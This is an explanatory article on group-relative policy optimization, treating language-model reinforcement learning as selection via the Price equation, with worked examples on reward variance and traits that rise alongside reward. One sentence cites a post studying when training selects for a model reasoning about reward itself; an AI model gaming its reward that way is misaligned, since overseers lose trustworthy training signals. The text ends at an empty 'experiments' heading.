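# Group-relative policy optimization as selection: output variance, improvement and correlated traits

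## Group-relative training and the vocabulary of selection

Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO) trains a language model by reinforcement learning. The model answers the same question many times, a scoring procedure grades the answers, and training makes answers like the better ones more probable. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on a mathematics model from the company DeepSeek, introduced the method. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, call it the workhorse of current training on reasoning problems whose answers a machine can check. Breeders and evolutionary biologists already have mathematics for similar processes, in which a varied population changes because some members contribute more to the future than others. Some of that mathematics applies to GRPO exactly and some only by analogy, and distinguishing the two requires terms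 from both machine learning and biology.

### One training step

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or fragment of a word). The program draws tokens at random from those probabilities, so each run can produce a different text. Researchers call the model, seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt, the *policy*. A *completion* is one sampled answer, including any written reasoning before the final result.

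In each GRPO step, the training program takes a batch of prompts and draws a *group* of G completions for each prompt from the current policy. Bay and Yearick give 8 or 16 as the conventional group size, though *DeepSeekMath* used 64. A checker then assigns each completion a reward, usually 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. It may compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution, or run tests on code written for a programming task. *DeepSeekMath* scored completions with a reward model, a second neural network that estimates quality, but practitioners now mostly pair GRPO with automatic checkers, as Wolfe explains in *Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO)*.

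The program next compares the completions within each group. It computes the mean reward μ and the standard deviation σ, a measure of how far rewards typically lie from the mean, and gives completion i an *advantage*:

A_i = (R_i − μ) / σ

where R_i is the completion's reward. Take a group of eight with three correct completions. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each correct completion has an advantage of about 1.29 and each incorrect one an advantage of about −0.77. Across the group the advantages sum to zero. If all eight are correct, or all eight wrong, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the group has nothing to teach; Bay and Yearick call such a group silent. (Researchers disagree about whether to divide by σ at all, since the division changes how much weight easy and hard prompts carry.)

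Last comes the update. For each completion, calculus gives the direction in which to move the model's parameters, its adjustable numerical weights, so as to raise the log-probability of that completion. The program multiplies each direction by the completion's advantage and averages:

g = (1/G) Σ A_i ∇ log π(y_i | x)

Here π(y_i | x) is the probability that the policy assigns to completion y_i given prompt x, and ∇ log π is the direction just described. A small move along g makes completions with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely. Every token in a completion has the same advantage, so if a completion reaches a correct answer through pointless steps, the update makes those steps more likely along with the answer.

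Two safeguards limit how far the policy moves. Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability further once it has changed by more than a set proportion. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty grows as the policy departs from a reference copy, usually the model from before reinforcement learning. The program then draws fresh completions from the updated policy and repeats the procedure.

GRPO uses groups of completions to make training cheaper. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), compares each completion's reward with the forecast of a *critic*, a separate network that predicts how much reward to expect. The critic is typically about as large as the model being trained, and it is hard to train well when only the last token of an answer receives a score. GRPO drops the critic and uses the group's average reward instead of its forecast. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026),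 in *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization*, call this substitution GRPO's key ingredient and attribute the method's popularity largely to R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek trained with it.

### What a breeder does

A breeder has four bean plants, 40, 50, 60 and 70 cm tall, and wants taller ones. The four plants are the population and height is the *trait*. The breeder saves seed from only the two tallest. This is *selection*, where some members of the population contribute more to the next generation than others, depending on their traits.

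A plant's *fitness* is the size of its contribution. If the two chosen plants supply equal amounts of seed, each contributes twice the bed's average and the others contribute nothing, so the relative fitnesses are 0, 0, 2 and 2. The chosen parents average 65 cm, compared with 55 cm for the whole bed.

*Variance* measures how much the plants differ in height. It is the average squared distance from the mean, which is 125 square centimetres in this bed. If all four plants were the same height, the variance would be zero, and even the strictest selection would not shift the mean. *Covariance* measures whether two quantities rise and fall together. The covariance of fitness and height is the average of each plant's relative fitness times its height, minus the product of average relative fitness and average height. Here that is 65 − (1 × 55) = 10 cm, which equals the difference between the parents'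 average height and the whole bed's.

That agreement holds for any population and any trait. *Short-term Changes in the Mean*, a textbook chapter on quantitative genetics, calls it the Robertson–Price identity, which states that the shift selection produces in the mean of a trait, before reproduction, equals the covariance between relative fitness and the trait. The identity applies even to traits the breeder never looks at. If the taller beans happen to have darker leaves, leaf colour covaries with fitness too, and the chosen parents will have darker leaves, on average, than the bed as a whole.

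The plants a breeder selects can contribute seed in different proportions from those the breeder intended. Suppose the 70 cm plant sets only 50 seeds while the 60 cm plant sets 150. The breeder has chosen the same plants as before, but their relative fitnesses are now 1 and 3, and their mean height, weighted by seed, is 62.5 cm, so a quarter of the gain is lost. The chapter gives a correction for this case, in which poor fertility among extreme plants works against the breeder's choice.

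The word "fitness" can cause the same confusion. Altenberg (1995), in *The Schema Theorem and Price's Theorem*, observed that its meaning had changed between biology and computing. Biologists use it for the rate at which a type actually ends up represented in the next generation, while many computer scientists use it for the score they are trying to raise. In GRPO that score is the reward, which corresponds to the breeder's preference for tall plants. Fitness in the biological sense corresponds to the *reweighting ratio*, which is a completion's probability after an update divided by its probability before.

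### The correspondences

| Breeding | GRPO | Closeness of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Individual plant | Completion | Close, though completions have no parents |
| Population | Policy | Exact, with probabilities in place of head counts |
| Trait | Any measurable property of a completion, such as length | Exact |
| Breeder's preference | Reward | Close |
| Relative fitness | Reweighting ratio | Exact by definition |
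| Generation | One update | Exact as a before-and-after comparison, loose as biology |
| **Heritability** | **No settled counterpart** | **Needs the most care** |

The population is the whole range of completions that the policy could produce, each weighted by its probability. The group used in training is a sample from that population. The average of a trait over the population is the *trait level*, the counterpart of the mean height of the bean plants in the bed. Heritability is the share of a selected difference that appears in the next generation. A bean plant passes on height through its seed, but a completion has no direct offspring, because the updated policy generates every new completion afresh.

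A small calculation shows why the fitness row must contain the reweighting ratio rather than the reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) includes a toy policy in which every possible answer has its own adjustable score, and an answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score. One GRPO update changes an answer's score by the learning rate times the total advantage of that answer's copies in the group, divided by G. Suppose the possible answers to a sum are 12, 14, 15 and 18, each with probability 25%, and 14 is correct. The learning rate is 1, and a group of eight contains 14 three times, 12 twice, 15 three times and 18 not at all.

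| Answer | Reward | Copies in the group | Probability after the update | Reweighting ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 3 | 38.7% | 1.55 |
| 12 | 0 | 2 | 19.6% | 0.79 |
| 15 | 0 | 3 | 17.8% | 0.71 |
| 18 | 0 | 0 | 23.8% | 0.95 |

The three wrong answers have the same reward but three different fitnesses. The answer 15 loses more than the answer 12 does only because it was drawn one more time. Population geneticists call this kind of change *drift*, because it comes from chance in a finite sample and not from a systematic advantage. The answer 18 was never drawn, so it was not graded in this step, but it still becomes rarer because the four probabilities must add up to one.

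In a real language model, all completions depend on the same parameters, so an update computed from one prompt can change the probabilities of completions to quite different prompts. Clipping and the KL penalty also affect how rewards change the policy. The reweighting ratio includes all of these effects because it measures the actual change in each completion's probability, whatever the cause. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) uses the same definition for learning algorithms generally, with relative fitness describing the actual change in frequency even where a constraint keeps that change from following performance. Calculating fitness under this definition requires comparing the policy before and after the update, because the rewards alone don't determine it.

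### Three things called variance

*Output variance* is how much the sampled completions differ from one another in wording, length, method, final answer, tone or any other respect. *Reward variance* is how much the rewards of completions to one prompt differ. Suppose a checker gives a reward of 1 to correct completions and 0 to wrong ones. Eight completions that are wrong in very different ways have high output variance but no reward variance, while eight nearly identical derivations, four of which get the last digit wrong, have little output variance but the maximum reward variance. If the policy succeeds on a prompt with probability p, its reward variance on that prompt is p(1 − p), which is highest, at 0.25, when half the completions succeed and zero when all or none do.

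*Gradient noise* is the scatter of the estimated update, g, around its average over infinitely many groups. It does not directly measure how varied the completions are. In the toy example, another draw of eight completions from the same policy might have contained one correct answer, or four, and about one time in ten it would have contained none. Each draw gives a different g, and the scatter shrinks as the number of completions grows.

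Reinforcement learning researchers use "variance reduction" to mean reducing gradient noise. The standard method is to subtract a baseline from the rewards. Bay and Yearick note that a baseline that does not depend on the particular completion leaves the average direction of the update unchanged. PPO used a critic to provide the baseline, and GRPO uses the group mean. Zhou and colleagues prove that in the large-sample limit the group mean works as well as a critic with perfect knowledge of the expected reward would. An engineer can want less variance and a breeder more without contradiction, because the engineer wants a steadier estimate of the update direction, while the breeder wants differences to select among.

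The selection account of GRPO depends on reward variance, because reward can favour one completion over another only if their rewards differ. Reward variance comes from output variance, which also includes differences between completions that don't affect reward. Output variance matters for unrewarded traits too, because selection can change a trait only if completions differ in it and those differences correlate with the reweighting ratio. Gradient noise is a source of drift, which is change due to chance rather than selection.

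### How the two fields met

The link is older than language models. Price (1970), in *Selection and Covariance*, wrote the change in the frequency of a gene as a covariance, and presented the result as part of "a new mathematical treatment of selection in general". One example concerns students whose chance of passing a course depends on their IQ, where the same formula gives the difference in mean IQ between those who enter and those who finish. Altenberg (1994) applied the theorem to genetic algorithms, which are search programs that recombine and mutate candidate solutions, and showed that such a program beats random search only if fitter parents tend to have more offspring of exceptional fitness. Altenberg (1995) reviewed that result and used Price's theorem again to explain why the schema theorem, the usual explanation of the power of genetic algorithms, has no bearing on how well one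 performs. Raab, de Alfaro and Liu (2022), in *Conjugate Natural Selection*, proved that natural gradient descent, a variant of gradient descent that measures the size of a step by how much the distribution changes, is the best available approximation to the replicator equation, a standard model of evolution in which types grow when their fitness exceeds the average. GRPO's update makes no such correction, so the theorem does not cover it as it stands. Frank then placed natural selection, Bayesian updating and most common training algorithms under one scheme derived from Price's equation. Work on language models came later. *Physics of RL*, a post, uses a toy model to study when reinforcement learning would select for reasoning about reward itself, and conjectures that more diverse training makes this likelier. Soubki and colleagues, in late 2026, derived Price's equation for a step of language-model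 training and checked it against small models trained with GRPO.

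## The Price equation for one training step

The covariance of fitness and height is the difference between the mean height of a breeder's chosen parents and that of the whole bed. It doesn't include any difference in height between parents and their offspring, such as when a 70 cm plant's offspring reach only 62 cm. Price's full equation has a second term for this difference, and Soubki and colleagues arrive at the same two terms for a step of language-model training.

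### The derivation

Let s(x, y) be the *trait score* of completion y to prompt x. It could be the number of tokens, or 1 if the completion agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. The trait level T is the average score over prompts from a fixed distribution and completions from the policy. The policy is π before the update and π′ after it, and the reweighting ratio ω is π′(y|x)/π(y|x). E is an average over the old policy and E′ is an average over the new one.

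The change in trait level is the new average minus the old:

ΔT = E′[s′] − E[s]

The score also has a prime, because the update may change the score of a completion whose text stays the same. Now, an average over the new policy equals an average over the old policy in which each completion counts ω times. A completion that has doubled in probability counts double. So

ΔT = E[ω s′] − E[s]

Split the new score into the old score plus its change, s′ = s + Δs:

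ΔT = E[ω s] − E[s] + E[ω Δs]

By definition, the covariance of ω and s is E[ω s] − E[ω] E[s]. The new probabilities must sum to one, so the average of ω over the old policy is exactly one, and the first two terms are that covariance:

ΔT = Cov(ω, s) + E[ω Δs]

This is the Price equation. Cov(ω, s) is the *selection term*, the change from making some completions more frequent and others less frequent. E[ω Δs] is the *transmission term*, the change from the same completions scoring differently than before.

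The derivation's one condition is that any completion possible after the update was already possible before it. A language model that samples from its full distribution meets this condition because it gives every token some probability. Sampling that cuts off unlikely tokens can violate it, because the update may raise a token from just below the cutoff to above it. Soubki and colleagues sampled without a cutoff.

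These lines don't involve rewards or advantages, so the equation also holds for other kinds of training, or for a random change to the model's weights. It holds for each prompt separately too, because ω averages to one over the completions to any single prompt. Differences between prompts therefore contribute nothing to selection. For example, completions can get longer during training only because of differences in length among completions to the same prompt, not because proofs are longer than answers to yes-or-no questions.

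Gardner (2020) points out in *Price's equation made clear* that every kind of selection has the form of a covariance, but a covariance describes selection only if one of its two variables is a relative fitness. The reweighting ratio is a relative fitness by definition, but reward is not, so a correlation between reward and some trait in a batch of completions is not by itself a selection term.

### When the same completion changes its score

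A completion is a fixed string of tokens, so whether it contains an apology or agrees with a user's wrong guess doesn't depend on which version of the model produced it. For any trait that a fixed procedure measures from the text, Δs is zero and selection accounts for the whole change. But if the model under training also grades its own completions for politeness, it may score the same text differently as its weights change, which would make the transmission term nonzero.

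Traits inside the network are less simple because training changes the weights, which can change a trait's value for the same text. Researchers often measure a concept by projecting the activations at some layer (the numbers the network computes there while processing a text) onto a direction associated with the concept. Suppose a feature has activation 2 on half of a model's completions and 0 on the rest, for a trait level of 1. An update rotates the network's representation slightly without changing the probability of any completion, and the activation on the first half falls to 1.5. The trait level falls to 0.75, with a selection term of zero and a transmission term of −0.25. Someone who tracked only the trait level might conclude that the concept had become rarer in the model's answers, even though the model still writes the same texts just as often.

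Refitting the direction at every checkpoint could follow the concept as it rotates, but it would also change the scoring procedure. When Soubki and colleagues tested internal features, they kept the direction fixed and trained only the layers above the one they measured, which makes the transmission term zero by construction. They concede that freezing the other layers may be impractical in realistic training.

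Gardner describes transmission as an umbrella term for every change that does not come from changing frequencies. A large transmission term, such as −0.25, therefore shows that selection didn't cause that part of the change, but not what did.

### From the ratio to the advantage

So far, ω can only be measured after the update. Calculating it from rewards requires a rule for how advantages change probabilities. The simplest rule assumes that each completion has its own adjustable score, or *logit*, as in the toy policy with the answers 12, 14, 15 and 18. It also assumes that the update follows the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by the change in the distribution rather than the change in the parameters, as the ordinary gradient does.

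Raab and colleagues illustrate the difference with a journey from Rome to Chicago. The cities have nearly the same latitude, so a straight line between them on a grid of latitudes and longitudes runs almost due west. On the globe, the shortest route starts out north-west. Parameters are like the grid coordinates, because equal changes in them can produce very unequal changes in what the model does.

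With one logit per completion, the natural gradient simply adds the learning rate η times the advantage to each logit. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) identifies the result with multiplicative weights, a much older algorithm for choosing among options:

π′(y) = π(y) exp(ηA(y)) / Z

Z makes the new probabilities sum to one. Dividing the new probability of y by π(y) gives the reweighting ratio ω, and taking logarithms gives log ω = ηA − log Z, the form in *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024). The advantage A here uses the mean and standard deviation of reward under the policy, which the sample values from a very large group would closely approximate.

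Of all possible policies, the same update also produces the one that maximises η times the expected advantage, minus the KL divergence from the current policy. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) calls this version "GRPO with KL regularization", which is easily confused with GRPO's usual KL penalty. The usual penalty measures distance from the reference copy rather than from the policy one step earlier.

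When η is small, exp(ηA) is close to 1 + ηA. The average advantage is zero, so Z is close to 1, and ω is roughly 1 + ηA. Putting that into the selection term gives, for any trait with a fixed score,

ΔT ≈ η Cov(A, s)

If the steps shrink towards zero and training becomes continuous, the policy follows

dπ(y)/dt = π(y) (A(y) − Ā)

where Ā is the average advantage and the learning rate sets the unit of time. This is the replicator equation of evolutionary theory, with advantage in the place of payoff. A completion grows in proportion to how common it already is and to how far it exceeds the average. Two equally good completions therefore keep the same ratio to each other throughout. A completion with zero probability stays at zero, which is why, as Raab and colleagues note, modellers often add mutation to the equation.

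### Eight answers, worked through

Suppose a policy gives equal probability to eight answers to a problem, two of them correct. The checker gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Both correct answers and three of the six wrong ones begin by restating the question, but this does not affect the reward.

The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. A correct answer therefore has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.732, and a wrong one has −0.25/0.433 = −0.577. At a learning rate of 0.1, the exponential update gives the following.

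| | Correct, restates (2 answers) | Wrong, restates (3 answers) | Wrong, does not restate (3 answers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Trait score | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Advantage | +1.732 | −0.577 | −0.577 |
| Probability before, each | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| exp(0.1 × advantage) | 1.189 | 0.944 | 0.944 |
| Reweighting ratio ω | 1.183 | 0.939 | 0.939 |
| Probability after, each | 0.148 | 0.117 | 0.117 |

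The exponentials average 1.005, and dividing each by this average gives the reweighting ratios. Mean reward rises from 0.250 to 2 × 0.148, or about 0.296. The trait level rises from 0.625 to about 0.648, although restating the question earned no reward.

The small-step formula underestimates the changes in reward and in the trait by about 5%. Because the average advantage is zero, the covariance of advantage with any quantity is the average of their product. This is 2 × 1.732 / 8 = 0.433 for reward and (2 × 1.732 − 3 × 0.577) / 8 = 0.217 for the trait. Multiplying by the learning rate gives forecasts of +0.0433 and +0.0217, while the actual changes are +0.0457 and +0.0229. The exact selection term for the trait, Cov(ω, s), is 0.0229, which necessarily equals the actual change.

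The two formulas diverge at larger steps. At a learning rate of 2, the small-step formula gives a mean reward of 1.12, which is impossible because the maximum is 1. The exponential update gives 0.97, and the Price equation still holds. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026) notes that at very large rates, the update approaches choosing only the answers with the highest value.

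With rewards of 0 and 1, the covariance of advantage and trait equals the standard deviation of reward times the difference between the trait's frequency among correct answers and its frequency among wrong ones. Here that difference is 100% minus 50%, compared with 100% minus 0% for the reward itself, so the trait moves half as much as the reward. A trait present in half of the correct answers and all of the wrong ones would fall at the same speed. A trait present in all eight answers would not change.

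If training continues under this rule, the wrong answers stay as likely as each other, so the trait level is always one half plus half the mean reward. By the time the policy is always correct, it restates the question in every response.

### The ordinary gradient favours common answers

GRPO does not normally use the natural gradient. With one logit per completion, the ordinary gradient changes each logit by

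η × π(y) × A(y)

The extra factor is the completion's current probability, and it comes from sampling. A completion with probability 0.4 appears in groups four times as often as one with probability 0.1, and each copy contributes to the update. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives the same expression for the logit of a language model's next token. With this factor, the small-step change in a trait becomes η Cov(πA, s) instead of η Cov(A, s).

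In the eight-answer example every probability is 1/8, so the extra factor only slows the change. Mean reward goes from 0.250 to 0.255 in one step, and the trait level from 0.625 to 0.628. When probabilities are unequal, the factor also favors the more common of two equally rewarded answers. Suppose a policy solves a problem by algebra 40% of the time, solves it with a diagram 10% of the time, and is wrong in the same way the other 50%. Both correct solutions have an advantage of +1. At a learning rate of 0.1, the natural gradient makes each about 10% more likely. The ordinary gradient makes the algebraic solution 4.8% more likely and the diagram only 1.7%, so algebra's share of the correct answers grows even though both methods earn the same reward.

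*Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) calls the ordinary gradient's path a "warped" version of the replicator equation, in which the best options still come to dominate but the ratios among them are not preserved. Rad and colleagues make the same comparison for GRPO. They group completions into a few recurring ways of reasoning, each with its own logit, and find that the matrix that converts logit changes into probability changes acts twice under GRPO but once under the replicator equation. They also find that clipping does not alter the main direction of change as long as steps are small compared with the clipping thresholds.

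*Neural Replicator Dynamics* (Hennes, Morrill and colleagues, 2019) shows how the extra factor can slow learning. Its example is matching pennies, a game in which the learner wins a round by choosing the same side of a coin as the opponent. The opponent plays heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails for the rest. By the time of the switch, a learner using the ordinary gradient has made tails rare, so the push towards tails is tiny even though tails now wins. The learner's shortfall against the best single choice grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds, while that of multiplicative weights stays almost constant. With a third option that always loses, the ordinary gradient's shortfall grows in direct proportion to the number of rounds. Hennes and colleagues propose a one-line code change that removes the factor by bypassing the softmax (the function that turns logits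 into probabilities) when computing the gradient. A checker for mathematics problems applies the same standard throughout training, but the ordinary gradient also gives only a tiny push to a correct method that the policy seldom uses.

Real optimisers follow neither rule exactly, and a completion's own log-probability can serve as a trait for testing how much that matters. The negative of its average is the policy's *entropy*, a standard measure of how spread out the policy is. The update changes a completion's log-probability even though the text stays the same, so there is a transmission term, equal to the KL divergence between the new policy and the old. For small steps, this term shrinks with the square of the learning rate, and selection dominates. *No Free Lunch* (2025) accordingly gives the change in entropy under the natural gradient as approximately −η Cov(log π, A).

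*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compared formulas of this kind with the entropy changes in GRPO runs and found only weak correlations. It hypothesises that the correlations are weak because the theory assumes plain gradient steps, while the runs used a different optimiser. This result is evidence against replacing ω with the advantage in a real language model, but not against the Price equation, which uses the probabilities that training actually produced.

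### Frank's version: covariance times force

Frank rewrites the equation for several traits at once, in what he calls the force-metric-bias law:

Δθ̄ = M f + b + ξ

Here θ̄ is the list of average trait values, and M is the covariance matrix of the traits, with variances on the diagonal and covariances elsewhere. The "force" f is a list of regression slopes, each giving how much fitness rises with one trait when the others are held constant. The "bias" b is the transmission term, and ξ is noise that averages zero. The selection term reduces to M f because the residual from a least-squares fit of fitness to the traits is uncorrelated with every trait, so it drops out of the covariance. Evolutionary biologists know M f as the Lande equation.

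The eight answers fit this form with two traits, correctness and restating the question. Correctness has a variance of 0.1875, restating has a variance of 0.234, and their covariance is 0.094. Fitness depends only on correctness, since all the wrong answers have the same ratio, so the slope is 1.183 − 0.939 = 0.244 for correctness and zero for restating. Multiplying the covariance matrix by these slopes gives 0.1875 × 0.244 = 0.046 for correctness and 0.094 × 0.244 = 0.023 for restating, the same changes as before. For restating, the plain selection term gives only the total change of 0.023. Frank's form separates this change into a direct force on restating, which is zero, and the effect of the force on correctness, which reaches restating through the covariance.

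The separation depends on which traits are included. If correctness is omitted, the slope of fitness on restating the question becomes 0.098, which makes it look as if training favours restatement for its own sake. The product M f still gives the right change in the trait, but its interpretation is wrong. The same error can occur in a real training run, because nobody has a complete list of the traits that matter.

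Ordinary neural-network training has a single list of weights and no population of alternatives, so in Frank's scheme the regression slopes become gradients and M becomes a matrix that the algorithm supplies. Newton's method uses the inverse of the curvature of the performance function. Plain gradient descent uses the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike. Adam, a widely used optimiser for language models, rescales each weight's step and adds momentum from earlier steps, which Frank counts as part of b. GRPO therefore involves two different matrices. The optimiser supplies one over the model's weights, while the covariance matrix of traits is measured over completions and nobody sets it directly.

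Frank says the law is "not an empirical hypothesis". He distinguishes describing a change, which means computing fitness from the frequencies before and after, from deducing one, which means calculating the new frequencies from a performance rule. In this sense, Cov(ω, s) is a description and the exponential update is a deduction. Whether a descriptive identity can support predictions is a separate question.

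### Raab and colleagues: policies with fewer parameters than answers

The replicator equation changes each completion's probability independently, but a real network can't do this because all its completions share parameters. To measure how closely a network's policy can follow the equation, Raab and colleagues square the difference between each completion's actual growth rate and its rate in the equation, then average over the policy. Natural gradient descent makes this average as small as the parameters allow, and it is zero when each completion has its own parameter.

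Their second theorem is that a restricted policy under natural gradient descent follows the replicator's covariance rule exactly for traits that are weighted sums of the *score functions*. These functions are the derivatives of a completion's log-probability with respect to each parameter, so the traits are roughly those that the parameters can adjust directly. Other traits may change at different speeds from those given by the rule.

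The eight answers show how large the difference can be. Suppose the policy has a single parameter instead of eight logits, and this parameter raises or lowers the probability of all five restating answers together. The trait still rises by 0.217 times the learning rate, because restating is exactly what the parameter adjusts. Correctness can rise only because two of the five restating answers happen to be correct. It rises by 0.087 times the learning rate, a fifth of its previous rate, and can never exceed 40%, even if the policy always restates the question. The covariance of advantage and reward is still 0.433, so it now overestimates the improvement by a factor of five. The selection term computed from the actual reweighting ratios remains exact.

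Using this theorem to choose updates for a large model would take a lot of computation. The natural gradient requires inverting a matrix with one row and one column per parameter, and the computation needed grows faster than the square of the number of parameters. Raab and colleagues point to faster methods that solve the underlying least-squares problem directly, but in their own demonstrations they evolve Gaussian distributions with a few parameters.

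## Reward variance and the speed of improvement

Reward is itself a measurable property of a completion, so it can serve as the trait in the Price equation. If the program doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the advantage is R − μ, and the small-step formula η Cov(A, s) becomes

ΔE[R] ≈ η Cov(R − μ, R) = η Var(R)

The covariance of reward with itself is its variance, so mean reward rises in proportion to reward variance. In the eight-answer example, a learning rate of 0.1 raises mean reward by 0.1 × 0.1875, or about 0.019.

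### Fisher's theorem

The biological version of this result is the "fundamental theorem of natural selection", which the statistician and geneticist Ronald Fisher published in 1930. It equates the rate of increase in fitness with the genetic variance in fitness. Baez (2021) explains in *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* that a population's mean fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness only under very restrictive conditions, although some readers took Fisher to mean that it always does.

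The change in mean fitness, like the change in the mean of any trait, is the sum of a selection term and a transmission term. Under the replicator equation, the selection term always equals the variance in fitness. The transmission term accounts for changes in the fitnesses themselves, for instance when a type does worse as it becomes common. Price, and later the geneticists Ewens and Edwards, argued that Fisher meant his theorem to describe only the selection term. Ewens concluded that on this reading the theorem lacks "the substantial biological statement that Fisher claimed".

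With a fixed checker, the transmission term is zero, so mean reward never falls under the replicator equation. This is no longer guaranteed if the grader changes during training. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) describes DR Tulu, a system that revises its scoring criteria as the policy improves. Mean reward could then fall because the criteria became stricter, even as the answers improved.

Fisher's word "genetic" also matters, because a population can vary in ways that are not inherited. In training, shared parameters can similarly prevent some of the variance in outputs from producing improvement. In the earlier policy with a single adjustable parameter, correctness rose at a fifth of the rate predicted from its variance.

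*Learning from Failures* (2026) used small artificial policies to test how improvement depends on reward variance. It compared policies trained on reward-weighted examples with policies trained by plain imitation, at four strengths of regularization (a penalty that limits how far the policy moves). The gain over imitation tracked reward variance divided by regularization strength, which is the formula above with the inverse of regularization strength replacing the learning rate.

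### How the update rule changes the exponent

Unlike this simple case, GRPO normally divides by the standard deviation and follows the ordinary gradient. Both differences change how strongly the gain depends on variance. Take a prompt whose reward is 1 or 0, with a success rate p, so that σ² = p(1 − p), and suppose the group is very large.

Under the natural gradient with one logit per completion, raw rewards give a gain of ησ². Standardized rewards divide this by σ, leaving ησ.

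The ordinary gradient needs one more step. Let D be the average of ∇ log π over correct completions minus its average over wrong ones. The gradient of the success rate is then

∇p = E[(R − p) ∇ log π] = σ² D

A step of η∇p raises p by about η|∇p|², which is ησ⁴|D|². With standardized rewards, the step is η∇p/σ and the gain is about ησ³|D|². *Goldilocks RL* (2026) derives one factor of σ, which comes from the size of the standardized gradient. The other σ² arises because the change in success rate is approximately the dot product of the step with ∇p, whose size is σ²|D|.

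For a policy with one correct and one wrong answer, |D|² equals 2 at every success rate. For the eight answers it is 2/3, which reproduces the earlier gain from 0.250 to 0.255. In a real network |D| may vary with p, so the powers in the table apply when |D| is constant.

| Update rule | Gain proportional to | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.05 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural gradient, standardized rewards | σ | 0.500 | 0.218 | 2.3 |
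| Natural gradient, raw rewards | σ² | 0.250 | 0.048 | 5.3 |
| Ordinary gradient, standardized rewards | σ³ | 0.125 | 0.010 | 12 |
| Ordinary gradient, raw rewards | σ⁴ | 0.063 | 0.002 | 28 |

Only the ratios can be compared between rows, because each rule can have its own learning rate. Standard GRPO is closest to the σ³ row. By this estimate, a prompt that the policy solves one time in twenty improves twelve times more slowly than one it solves half the time. Adam's rescaling is the same for every prompt in a batch, so the comparison between prompts still roughly holds.

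Standardizing helps hard prompts because it gives rare successes more weight. *SPPO* (2026) shows that in a large group, a correct completion has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p) and a wrong one has −√(p/(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. At p = 0.5 these are +1 and −1, while at p = 0.05 they are about +4.4 and −0.23. Dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change which policy is best for a single prompt, because GRPO still maximizes a quantity that rises with the success rate, as *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows.

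The differences add up over a whole run. If training follows one of these rates continuously until the policy succeeds half the time, starting from a success rate of 0.5% instead of 5% takes 1.3 times as long under the σ rule, 1.8 times under σ², 3.4 times under σ³ and 8.4 times under σ⁴. Real groups are small, which slows learning on hard prompts further. At p = 0.05, about two-thirds of groups of eight would contain no correct answer and give no signal.

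All four rules treat a prompt with a 95% success rate like one with a 5% rate, and all favour prompts near 50%. Developers already use this pattern to choose training prompts. According to *LLM-as-a-Tutor*, some discard prompts with very high or very low success rates, and others sample prompts in proportion to their reward variance.

### Razin and colleagues: accurate rewards can be slow

The derivation so far covers right-or-wrong rewards. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a reward model learns from people's preferences between answers and then grades the policy's completions. Developers mostly judge reward models by *accuracy*, the share of answer pairs that the model ranks correctly. Accuracy depends only on the order of the rewards. A reward model that scores three answers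 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52 can be as accurate as one that scores them 0, 0.5 and 1, but it provides a much weaker training signal because its scores are so close together.

Their main theorem concerns the time needed to raise expected reward by a fixed amount. For any language model that generates text token by token, trained with exact gradients and very small steps, this time is at least a constant times

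(average initial reward variance)^(−1/3)

The bound applies both to the reward used in training and to the true reward it stands for. Its constant depends on the size of the desired gain, the KL penalty, the maximum length of a completion and how sensitive the logits are to the parameters. Reducing the variance by a factor of a thousand makes the minimum time ten times longer. For policies with one logit per completion, Razin and colleagues prove a stronger bound that scales with the inverse square root of the variance, so the same reduction makes the minimum time about 32 times longer.

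The proof first shows that low variance makes the gradient small. It separates completions whose reward is within c of the mean from those farther away. The rewards near the mean are almost equal, so together these completions contribute an amount at most proportional to c to the gradient. Completions farther away can each have a large effect, but their total probability is at most the variance divided by c², by Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can be far from its mean. Setting c to the cube root of the variance makes both limits proportional to that cube root.

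The proof shows that a small initial gradient can't grow quickly, because the reward variance grows at a rate at most proportional to its own 4/3 power. Variance that starts low therefore stays low for a time at least proportional to the inverse cube root of its initial value, and the parameters barely move during that time.

This is a minimum time, and actual training can take much longer. Under the σ⁴ rule, the time needed to raise a rare success to 50% probability grows roughly as 1/p, or as the inverse of the variance.

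The theorem implies that an accurate reward model can train a policy more slowly than an inaccurate one. For a policy with one logit per completion, Razin and colleagues construct a perfectly accurate reward model whose rewards are all nearly equal, so that training with it can take arbitrarily long. They also construct a reward model that gives a high reward to one good answer and ranks nearly every other pair wrongly, yet raises the true reward within a time inversely proportional to that answer's initial probability. Another theorem shows that the best reward model depends on the policy, because how much the rewards vary depends on which completions the policy produces.

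### The experiments

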